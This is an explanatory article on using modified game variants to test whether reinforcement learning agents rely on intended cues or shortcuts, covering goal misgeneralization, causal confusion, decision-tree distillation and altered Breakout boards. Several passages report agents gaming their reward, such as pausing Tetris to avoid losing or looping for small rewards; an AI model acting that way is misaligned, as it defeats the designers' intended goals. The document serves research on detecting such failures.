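# Modified game variants as tests of whether reinforcement learning agents use intended cues

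## Agents, cues, shortcuts and readable policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Researchers often train agents on video games, where the score serves as the reward and anyone can watch the agent play.

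A high score does not show which cues an agent used. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that learn to place their own paddle by looking at the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Ordinary matches don't reveal this shortcut because the ball and the opponent's paddle move together. Researchers test for it by altering the game so that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball, then observing how the trained agent plays.

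### What reward teaches and what it leaves open

Training produces a policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The usual aim is a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. Many algorithms learn a value q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest value. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives the update rule for one such algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN). After each step, DQN compares its old estimate q(s, a) with r + γ·max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap. Over many steps, the estimates for earlier moves come to include the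 points those moves led to.

The reward does not show why the agent moved up or down. A cue is any feature of the game state that a policy may use to choose its action. Suppose two cues indicate the same action in every state the agent meets in training. A policy that uses the first cue and a policy that uses the second then make the same moves, visit the same states and collect the same reward, so more training on the same game cannot separate them by score.

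Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can both do well on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some rules over others.

In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network with three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore sort them correctly by shape, by location or by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller). It learned to use location, and it fell to random guessing once location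 no longer matched category. A convolutional network could not have learned this rule because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so the architecture affected which of the three rules was learned. Game-playing networks such as DQN put fully connected layers after the convolutional ones, so they can still use position.

Geirhos and colleagues also relay a story, from a personal communication, about rats that navigated a maze by the smell of its paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences of colour, which was odd because their colour vision is poor. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Modified games test agents by the same logic.

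In real games, two cues are seldom perfectly correlated. When they occasionally disagree, the reward contains some information about which one matters, but possibly too little to change what the agent learns. In a small grid game built by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, more so than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included some stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

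### Atari, Procgen and the agents that play them

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the oldest platform relevant here, which wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, so that the console's games become reinforcement learning problems with a common interface. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the joystick allows 18 actions, and the reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, so a researcher can work out which byte holds, say, the height of a paddle. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) did this for more than forty games, partly by overwriting bytes and watching what changed on the screen. Their software turns the memory into a list of named objects with positions, sizes and colours. An agent that receives this list instead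 of the raw screen is called object-centric.

The original platform was fully deterministic and each game began in the same state, so an agent could score by memorising a good sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues therefore recommended "sticky actions", which make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action whatever the agent chooses. This prevents agents from relying on memorised sequences, but it doesn't reduce the correlation between the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

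Procgen addresses memorisation in another way. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built 16 games in which a program generates the levels, varying the layout, the artwork and where things appear. They trained agents on 500 levels and tested them on the full range. Agents overfitted badly to small sets of levels and needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test scores. But the unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels. If the generator always puts the goal in the same place, a policy that relies on that position will still pass the test. Held-out levels can therefore reveal that an agent has memorised layouts, but detecting its reliance on the goal's position requires a change to the generator.

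*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the usual preprocessing for Atari agents, which dates from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an early DQN paper. Software converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 by 84 pixels and crops it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It keeps one frame in every three or four and gives the network the last four of these as a stack, which shows where a ball is heading as well as where it is. If someone modifies a game by recolouring an object, such an agent receives only a change of brightness, if anything. The agent can also use everything inside the crop as a cue, whether intended or not. Procgen agents normally receive a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, because Cobbe and colleagues found that stacking frames made little difference there.

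The names of four agent families recur in the experiments:

- DQN learns a value for each possible action and takes the action with the highest one.
- A3C, from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trains an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, with many copies playing in parallel and updating the network asynchronously.
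- IMPALA, in the words of the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is "a distributed actor-critic agent".
- PPO limits how much the policy gains from moving away from its previous version in a single update; *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) gives the clipping formula that does this.

The name IMPALA is confusing because it refers to both an agent and the convolutional network introduced with it. The standard Procgen agent is a PPO agent that uses the IMPALA network.

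### Shortcuts, wrong goals and wrong rewards

The intended cue is the one that the designer expects a competent player to use, such as the ball in Pong. It is not a property of the game itself, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as the intended solution depends on who is judging. A shortcut is reliance on a cue that predicts the right action in training but may not do so elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut more strictly, as a rule that succeeds on data like the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. Under their definition, researchers cannot call a policy a shortcut until it has failed somewhere. Under the broader definition, they can claim that an agent relies on a shortcut and then test that claim.

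Goal misgeneralization is a narrower idea. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define it as a case where an agent trained on a reward R earns little of that reward after the environment changes, because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward R′. To make "capably" precise, they compare two probabilities for the agent's path through the game: the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would produce it, and the probability that an arbitrary policy with no goal would. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the path is, on average, more likely to come from the agent with a goal.

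Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be able to do the intended task in the new setting. In their example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as well as before but followed the bot from one penalty to the next, even though its observations included its past reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This second failure is a loss of competence, and it is usually less harmful to the score, because doing nothing scores around zero while following the wrong bot scores well below zero.

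If a policy relies on a shortcut and the cue behind it is removed, the agent may skillfully pursue the wrong thing or may act incompetently. Only the first is goal misgeneralization under these definitions, although papers on game agents often use "misalignment" for both. A low score on a modified game does not distinguish them, so someone has to look at what the agent did. Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally.

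Later work treats the training objective as part of the cause. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalises the case where a proxy goal and the intended goal reward similar behaviour in training but not in deployment. In this setting, goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average return over levels, but not when it approximately minimises the worst-case expected regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return). In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomised training, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

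All of this assumes that the reward was specified correctly. A misspecified reward is a separate fault, in which the designers reward the wrong behaviour and the agent learns it. Bellemare and colleagues found mild cases in Tennis and Double Dunk, where a baseline that took no action beat every learning agent because it never lost a point. Machado and colleagues mention agents that collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what people would consider the main aim of the game. Such behaviour is visible in the training game, alongside a good score, so a modified version isn't needed to find it. With goal misgeneralization, both the score and the behaviour look fine until something changes.

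The term "shortcut learning" is used inconsistently. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to an agent that paused Tetris to avoid losing, though the agent exploited a loophole in the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single system's goal can be specified imperfectly and then also generalised badly.

### Decision trees and saliency maps

To suspect a shortcut, a researcher needs some idea of how the agent decides. A neural network is a poor place to look for one. A readable policy is one that a person can follow step by step, and the commonest form is a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about named quantities and ends in an action. An invented example for Pong fits in three lines:

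```
if the ball is above the player's paddle: move up
else if the ball is below the player's paddle: move down
else: stay
```

With "the opponent's paddle" in place of "the ball" in both lines, the tree describes the shortcut. The two trees would mostly choose the same actions in normal play, but the difference is obvious when you read them.

Decision trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning, so researchers usually train a network first and distil it into a tree. The best-known method is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). The trained network, called the oracle, plays some games, and VIPER fits a tree to the recorded states and the action the oracle chose in each. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead to states that the oracle would have avoided. VIPER labels those states with the actions the oracle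 would have taken, adds them to the data and fits a new tree. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

It also weights each state in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the difference between the oracle's expected return from that state and its expected return after the worst available action. This gap is large where one wrong move loses the point and near zero where all moves are about equally good, so the tree need not copy the oracle closely in those low-gap states.

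On Atari Pong this gave a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score of 21, compared with 7,967 nodes for an older method without the weighting. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can always trace which rules led to an action in such a tree but cannot do the computation themselves, so it does not call deep trees interpretable.

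A bigger difficulty is that the tree does not show which cues the oracle used. In the Pong experiment, the oracle was a DQN that saw pixels, while the tree received only the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of the player's own paddle. If the DQN had relied heavily on the opponent's paddle, the tree could not have shown this, because that paddle was not among its inputs, and its perfect score would have been the same. The score shows only that information about the ball and the player's paddle is enough to win at Pong.

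A tree can behave differently from the network it was distilled from, even when both receive the same inputs. Bastani and colleagues also distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and both the tree and the network played perfectly in ordinary runs. A formal check then revealed a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillated and could miss the ball, though the original network did not fail there.

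A tree can misdescribe the network it was distilled from, and it is even weaker evidence about a different network. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, for example, train a small network on relations between objects, such as distances, and distil that network into a tree. The conventional agents they compare it with take stacks of frames as input. Another network may have different inputs, architecture and random initial weights, and these determine which cue an agent uses when several cues lead to the same reward. A shortcut in the tree shows that the game allows the shortcut and that one agent learned it. For any other agent, it is a shortcut hypothesis, meaning a claim that a given agent relies on a given unintended cue.

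A saliency map, or importance map, is computed from the network being studied and shows which parts of the screen most affect the agent's output. One way to make it is to blur a patch of the screen and measure how much the output changes. The map doesn't show what rule the agent follows. Suppose the map for a Pong agent highlights the opponent's paddle. The agent may be copying that paddle's height, or it may be tracking the ball, as intended, and using the opponent's position only to decide where to aim the return. Both policies are sensitive to the same pixels. Delfosse and colleagues criticize importance maps in general for marking an element as important without indicating why. A researcher who concludes from the map that the agent copies the paddle has only a hypothesis, just as if they had taken that rule from another agent's decision tree.

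## What a modified game can show: predictions, controls and rival explanations

A decision tree or a saliency map may suggest that an agent relies on a shortcut rather than the intended cue. Researchers can test this with a variant, a version of the training game in which they change one of the two cues and leave the other alone. They might remove, move or recolour the cue, or make it behave differently. The trained agent then plays the variant with no further training (a zero-shot test), and the researchers watch which cue its actions follow.

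*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A trained only in mazes with a sand floor when the pill was on the left and a grass floor when it was on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like A's training mazes, both agents reached the pill in about 99% of runs. The researchers then placed the pill at random without changing the floor. B still reached it 99.6% of the time, but A reached it only about half the time (54% for pills on the left, 47% for pills on the right). When they randomised the floor instead, A went to the side that had matched that floor in training about 99% of the time, and B's choices split almost evenly.

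Standard causal inference notation distinguishes these two kinds of evidence. P(T = left | R = left) is the probability that the agent turns left in runs where the pill is on the left. In A's training mazes, all those runs also have the same floor. P(T = left | do(R = left)) is the probability that the agent turns left after the experimenter has put the pill on the left, whatever the floor. Both probabilities were 0.996 for B, but for A the first was 0.996 and the second was 0.536.

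Moving the pill showed that some other cue was guiding A, but not which one. Déletang and colleagues note that identifying the other cue can be much harder than discovering the problem. In their maze, the floor was the obvious candidate. An Atari screen has many more candidates, and a tree or a saliency map helps there by suggesting which one to change.

### A falling object and its shadow

An invented game makes the predictions easier to compare. An object falls from the top of the screen, and its shadow stays on the ground directly beneath it. The player slides a basket along the ground to catch the object. The basket is sixteen pixels wide, so it catches anything that lands within eight pixels of its centre.

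A policy can steer by the object, by the shadow or by a mixture of the two. Write the place where the basket stops as

x = w·x(object) + (1 − w)·x(shadow)

With w = 1 the agent uses only the object, with w = 0 it uses only the shadow, and with w = ½ it averages them. In training, the object and the shadow always share a horizontal position, so every value of w puts the basket in the same spot and earns the same score. Suppose also that a fourth agent uses the object, as intended, but plays erratically on any screen that looks different from those in training.

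| Agent | Shadow removed | Shadow moved ten pixels right | Distant cloud recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-user | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Shadow-user | Has nothing to follow, mostly misses | Stops ten pixels right of the object, misses | Catches |
| Averager | Hard to predict | Stops five pixels right of the object, still catches | Catches |
| Fragile agent | Erratic, often misses | Erratic, misses in no consistent direction | Erratic, often misses |

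Removing the shadow lowers the score of both the shadow-user and the fragile agent. The averager's response is hard to predict because the formula requires a value for the shadow's position, and we can't know what a network will compute when the shadow is missing. Moving the shadow separates all four agents if the experimenter records where the basket stops. The basket stops 10(1 − w) pixels from the object, and this distance measures how heavily the agent relies on the shadow. The score is a cruder measure and would not distinguish the averager from the object-user.

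A real network may not follow such a simple formula. It might track the object while the object is high up, then the shadow near the ground. A careful test therefore moves the shadow by several distances, in both directions and at different moments of the fall.

### Why moving a cue tells more than removing it

Bayes' rule puts a number on the difference. Let S be the hypothesis that the agent relies on the shadow and F the hypothesis that it is merely fragile. After evidence E, the probability of S is

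P(S | E) = P(E | S)·P(S) / [P(E | S)·P(S) + P(E | F)·P(F)]

Suppose S and F are equally likely at first, and removing the shadow lowers the score with probability 0.9 if S is true and 0.6 if F is true. If the researcher removes the shadow and the score falls, the probability of S rises only from 0.50 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60.

Suppose instead that the researcher moves the shadow ten pixels to the right and the agent tries to make its catch at the shadow's new position. A shadow-user does this with probability 0.8, since the odd-looking screen might disrupt its play a little too. A fragile agent does it with probability 0.05, since it could go wrong in many other places. The probability of S becomes 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.025) = 0.94. These likelihoods are made up, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.94 has a general cause, which is that many faults lower a score but few of them send the basket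 to one particular wrong place.

A control can make the removal test somewhat more informative. Suppose recolouring the cloud lowers the score with probability 0.05 under S and 0.6 under F, independently of what happens when the shadow is removed. If the score falls without the shadow but not when the cloud is recoloured, the likelihoods are 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 under S and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under F. With equal priors, the probability of S is then 0.78.

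The calculation divides belief only among the hypotheses included in it. It leaves out, for example, an agent that averages, which would stop five pixels off, a result that neither S nor F predicts. Déletang and colleagues therefore recommend listing the rival mechanisms first, then choosing a manipulation under which they would probably produce different observations. In their example, a blue agent and a red agent step left or right together, one leading and the other copying it with occasional random moves. However long one watches them, the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5. The researchers then force red to step left. If blue also steps left, the probability that blue leads drops to 0.36, and if blue steps right, it rises to 0.82.

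### Other reasons for a lower score

An agent's score can fall on a variant for reasons other than a shortcut or general fragility. The variant may be harder, remove a source of points, or require a skill the agent never had reason to learn. Each of these possibilities needs its own control.

The control for unfamiliar input is a matched irrelevant change, which alters the picture about as much as the real test does but leaves both cues alone. A recoloured cloud is a poor match for a missing shadow because it is far from the action. Erasing a shadow-sized patch of ground elsewhere near the basket would be better. The change must also appear in the agent's input. If an Atari agent sees in greyscale, a new colour of the same brightness looks identical to the old one, so playing equally well after that change doesn't show that the agent can handle unfamiliar input.

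A modification that makes the game harder, such as making an object fall faster, may lower everybody's score. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that a lower score on a more complex version of a game does not establish that an agent learned the wrong thing, since it may just adapt badly. Testing human players on the variant after they practise on the original provides a check on difficulty, but not on the effect of unfamiliar input, because a person can ignore a strange colour that disrupts a network's play.

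In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her. She earns points for reaching the joey, collecting fruit and punching enemies. One of Blüml and colleagues' variants removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. This makes the climb safer, but an agent that used to earn part of its score by punching will earn less even if it climbs just as well. Blüml and colleagues subtract a randomly acting agent's score on each version of the game, which corrects for points that come without skill but not for points that only a skilled puncher would have earned. Correcting for those requires counting what the agent does, such as how often it reaches the joey.

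**A missing skill.** Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect a reward that could lie anywhere in a square room and another whose reward always lay in the southern quarter. The first collected it in about 99% of runs wherever they put it. The second succeeded in 99% of runs in the south, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. Déletang and colleagues read the differences among the other three quarters as partial generalisation, since a fixed rule such as "go south" doesn't obviously predict them. The first agent is the control, because it shows that the task is learnable. In the shadow game, the equivalent is an identical network trained from the start without shadows. If it learns to catch, the object alone provides enough information for such a network to learn the task. If it never does, perhaps because the object vanishes when the software shrinks the frame,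 the original agent had no usable alternative to the shadow.

Action-level measures are useful for more than explaining lost points. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations and take camera images and a written instruction as input. In one simulated task, a two-armed robot had to place a cube on a mat to its left or right, using the arm on that side. During training, the background was always brown for "left" and white for "right". When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 98% to 5%, and π0's fell from 94% to 0%.

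The two models failed in different ways despite those scores. π0 used the arm that matched the background in 100% of the swapped trials, while SmolVLA never did. In a second task, where the camera angle was the misleading cue, success rates of 10% and 0% accompanied shortcut rates of 0% and 99%, respectively. The background had still impaired SmolVLA's performance. When Gerigk and colleagues retrained it with a method that makes the task harder to infer from the image, its success in the swapped trials rose to 86%. Counting only the actions that follow a cue can therefore miss other failures the cue causes.

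### What would refute a shortcut hypothesis

A shortcut hypothesis can be refuted if it predicts what the agent will do. Suppose the researcher moves the shadow five, ten and twenty pixels to each side, and the basket still stops under the object. Then w is close to 1 and the agent does not use the shadow, at least in the situations tested. If the agent starts missing but its misses are unrelated to where the shadow moved, the result gives the hypothesis little support, however far the score fell.

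An unchanged score does not rule out that an agent uses the modified cue. The averager in the invented game keeps a perfect score when the shadow moves ten pixels, because the basket is wide enough to cover its error. Removing the shadow can also fail to reveal that a policy uses it. A policy might follow the shadow when there is one and the object when there isn't. It would play perfectly without shadows but miss whenever the shadow was moved.

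Relying on a shortcut does not always make a model less accurate. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set held 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. They added a label resembling a web-index entry to every factual question. They then gave the trained model new mathematics problems, each with and without the label, changing nothing else. On one set of problems, the label raised the share of unneeded search calls from 2.7% to 22.6%, while accuracy barely changed (54.0% without it, 53.4% with it). Measuring only accuracy would have hidden the label's effect, because the model could search, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

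Another of their cues, an instruction to put the answer between tags, did coincide with lower accuracy (48.8% compared with 57.4%). Whether a shortcut can be detected from the score therefore depends on the shortcut and the test, which is a good reason to record actions as well.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers don't know in advance which cues an ordinary game agent uses. To get around this, they can plant a misleading cue and compare agents trained with and without it.

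de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, did this with three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They first trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded its play. Then they trained networks to predict the expert's action from two consecutive frames. For one group, they drew a small number on each frame that gave the expert's previous action. The other group saw the same recordings without the number, using an identical network.

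Players often repeat their last move, so a number showing that move helps to predict the next one. On Pong, networks shown the number better predicted moves in recordings held back from training, but earned lower rewards when they played the game themselves. This happened because the number now showed the network's own last action instead of the expert's, and a network that copies its own last action can repeat a mistake indefinitely. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, but it is better known as causal confusion, the term in their title. In their driving example, a network whose input includes the dashboard brake light learns to brake only when the light is already on.

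Statistics on the recordings could not have exposed the misleading cue. In MountainCar, a simple control task to which the previous action was also added, that action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next one. This falls between the 0.377 and 0.707 bits shared by the two state variables that did influence the expert.

Letting the imitators play did expose their reliance on the planted number. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers and trained one network to imitate the expert with random subsets of them hidden. They then tried different subsets in the game and favoured the ones that earned more reward. On Pong and UpNDown, the resulting players did as well as comparable players that had never seen the planted number. On Pong, the researchers could also see that the method had discarded the planted number and kept the ball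 and paddles.

These were imitation learners, which never experience the results of their own moves during training. A reinforcement learning agent does, so if copying its last move loses points, the lower reward immediately discourages the habit. De Haan and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. GAIL, an imitation method that acts in the environment while it learns, trained about equally well with and without the cue, although it never got above chance on the Atari games. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often game agents trained on reward will take up a shortcut. It shows that an agent can predict held-out data well and still play poorly, and that researchers can trace the damage to the cue by training an otherwise identical agent without it.

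Later work dropped the drawn-on number. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies imitators that infer the previous action from a history of observations, without anyone adding it by hand. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene on an episode's initial state and use the result to decide which features to hide from the imitator.

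In the closest counterpart from reinforcement learning itself, *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) kept the rules of a task fixed and changed only what the agent saw. Each observation had two parts, f(s) and g(s), both computed from the same underlying state s. The function f was the same in every level, but g differed from level to level, so a policy that relied on g(s) could do well in the training levels and would go wrong in new ones.

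In the simplest case, a linear control problem with a single training level, they show that a policy can take a share α of its action from f(s) and 1 − α from g(s), and that every α gives the same optimal behaviour in training. The shadow game has the same structure, with w in place of α. For a one-step version of the problem, they prove that gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the part that depends on g(s), so the agent ends up as a kind of averager and does worse in new levels.

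How much an agent relied on g(s) also depended on its network. Song and colleagues hid f(s) altogether, so that a network could learn levels only by memorising them, and tested how many it could learn at once. In one such test, the convolutional network used with DQN learned 30 levels but not 50. The IMPALA network learned two but not five, and a larger version of it couldn't learn two.

They also found a shortcut they had not planted. In Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward was progress to the right, saliency maps for a trained agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target reward of 5,000 in the training levels. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward in unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the DQN-style network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, with a standard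 deviation of about 40 between runs. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the saliency maps alone, because it shows that seeing the scoreboard during training made agents generalise worse. However, the gain was only about 10%, and the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures. The experiment was also not a variant test, which would change the timer without retraining the agent.

### How often the cues have to agree

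Planted cues also let researchers set how reliable a shortcut is. Yang and colleagues varied what share of the training questions with the answer-tag instruction were search questions. They then measured how much the instruction increased needless searching on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Agreement between cue and search in training | Increase on DeepMath (percentage points) | Increase on GSM8K (percentage points) |
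|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect mostly disappears somewhere between 80% and 70%. That range is not a reliable guide to Atari, because it comes from one cue, one seven-billion-parameter model and a single training run at each setting. Procgen experiments that sometimes move a coin during training examine a similar question in game agents.

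Even when a cue agreed perfectly with the type of question, the model did not always learn to rely on it. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like labels to the mathematics problems instead, the model did not start running needless code on factual questions. Its accuracy on the mathematics had also stayed between 45% and 50%, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. They suggest that a model links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The meaning of the cue also mattered. The model did learn to answer the factual questions, but attaching code-like labels to them raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points.

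Timing may matter as well as frequency. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests image classifiers that could rely on texture, both with the texture suppressed and with the texture pointing to the wrong answer. Classifiers often failed both tests if texture had been highly predictive early in training. They did better with conflicting textures if texture had been less predictive at that stage, but further training on data rich in the shortcut could quickly undo the benefit. If game agents behave the same way, more training on the original game could change the result of a variant test.

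## Altered Breakout boards and the loss of score

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball at rows of bricks near the top. Breaking bricks earns points, and letting the ball past the paddle costs a life. A competent player has to know where the ball is heading and where the paddle is. The remaining bricks help with aiming, and the background is irrelevant.

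Several groups of researchers have altered Breakout and measured how a trained agent scored afterwards. They did not first state which cue they thought the agent was using, so readers have to infer the cue from which alterations lowered the score and which didn't.

### Boards that call for different play

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C agents on a standard board and tested them on four others without further training. The ball and the rewards followed the same rules throughout.

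- **Offset paddle:** the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- **Middle wall:** a wall in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it.
- **Random target:** a group of bricks vanishes when the ball hits any of them, then reappears somewhere else.
- **Juggling:** there are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in the air.

The table gives average scores and their spread. Scores can be negative because dropping a ball brings a penalty.

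| Variant | A3C, image only | A3C, image plus object labels | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

Kansky and colleagues tested A3C and, in a separate experiment with extra training, progressive networks, which extend A3C to learn a series of tasks. They discuss DQN only as background, though retellings sometimes describe the result as a failure of DQN. The A3C figures average the two best of five training runs, so if anything they overstate the agents' typical performance. The study gives no A3C score for the standard board, so nobody can calculate how far the agents' scores fell.

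The schema network in the last column works quite differently from A3C. It learns rules about how the game behaves and plans with them:

1. A vision system turns each frame into a list of entities. In these experiments, every pixel of every object was an entity, with 53 yes-or-no attributes for the part of a brick, paddle, wall or ball it might be.
2. Each rule, or schema, predicts one attribute or reward at the next time step. It fires when all its preconditions hold, such as certain attributes of nearby entities and perhaps a certain action. If several schemas predict the same thing, one of them firing is enough.
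3. The learning procedure adds schemas one at a time and accepts only those that make no false predictions on the data collected so far.
4. To choose its actions, the program looks a fixed number of steps ahead, picks the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. It then tries to avoid penalties along the way.

Kansky and colleagues gave the A3C agents in the middle column much of the same information about objects through 34 extra image channels. Four channels marked each pixel's object type, and thirty marked parts of the paddle. The labels may have helped with the offset paddle and with juggling, though the spreads are wide. They made no difference on the other two boards.

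The networks still lacked two things that the schema program had. Its schemas are templates that apply anywhere on the board, so it doesn't have to relearn a collision at each position. It also had a planner, which could find a new route to the bricks when a wall blocked the old one. An A3C policy trained on an open board has had no reason to learn to aim around anything, so its low score with the middle wall looks like a missing skill and is weak evidence of which cue it used. The offset paddle is a better test because it hardly changes what the player has to do. Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C had not learned how its actions control the paddle and how the paddle controls the ball. But a network that had learned this only for a paddle at one particular height would fail too.

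The schema network's advantage also depended on the setting. The games were deterministic, and the program received a perfect description of every object.

Another test came closer to measuring whether agents used a cue, in this case brick colour. Agents gained a point for hitting bricks of six colours and lost a point for hitting bricks of two others. The colours were mixed at random in training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one half of the board and all the bad ones on the other. The schema network averaged 5.77, A3C with labels 1.55 and A3C without them −3.80. Kansky and colleagues take this to mean that A3C had not learned which colours earned points. It may also never have learned to aim at one side, since doing so would have helped little in training, when good and bad bricks were mixed.

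In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN on alternative game modes that the makers of the original cartridges had included to entertain people. Researchers therefore had not designed the modes to trip up an agent, but they also could not choose which cue each mode changed. In mode 12 of Breakout, the bricks are invisible except for a brief flash when the ball hits them.

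After 50 million frames of training on the default mode, DQN scored 72.5 in that mode and 43.4 with the bricks hidden. A DQN trained from the start with hidden bricks scored 67.6, although its runs varied widely (standard deviation 32.4). Hiding the bricks therefore doesn't seem to make the game much harder for this algorithm, and most of the first agent's drop in score probably comes from what it had learned on the default board. That agent could still keep the ball in play without seeing the bricks, since repeating the single best action scores only 1.8 in this mode, far below its 43.4.

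### Shapes added to the background

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) drew extra shapes on the Breakout screen without changing the game's rules. They trained an A3C agent for 43 million frames, until it scored 302, then tested it on four altered versions.

| Addition to the screen | Score without further training | Score with frames translated back |
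|---|---|---|
| A brick-sized rectangle in a fixed place | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves between three places every 1,000 steps | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines of different sizes | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

The green lines sometimes hid part of the ball, so that version may have been slightly harder to play. The rectangle didn't hide the ball, so this can't explain the loss of score in that version. Mistaking the rectangle for a brick and aiming at it wouldn't explain the loss either, because an agent that was still returning the ball would have kept hitting real bricks.

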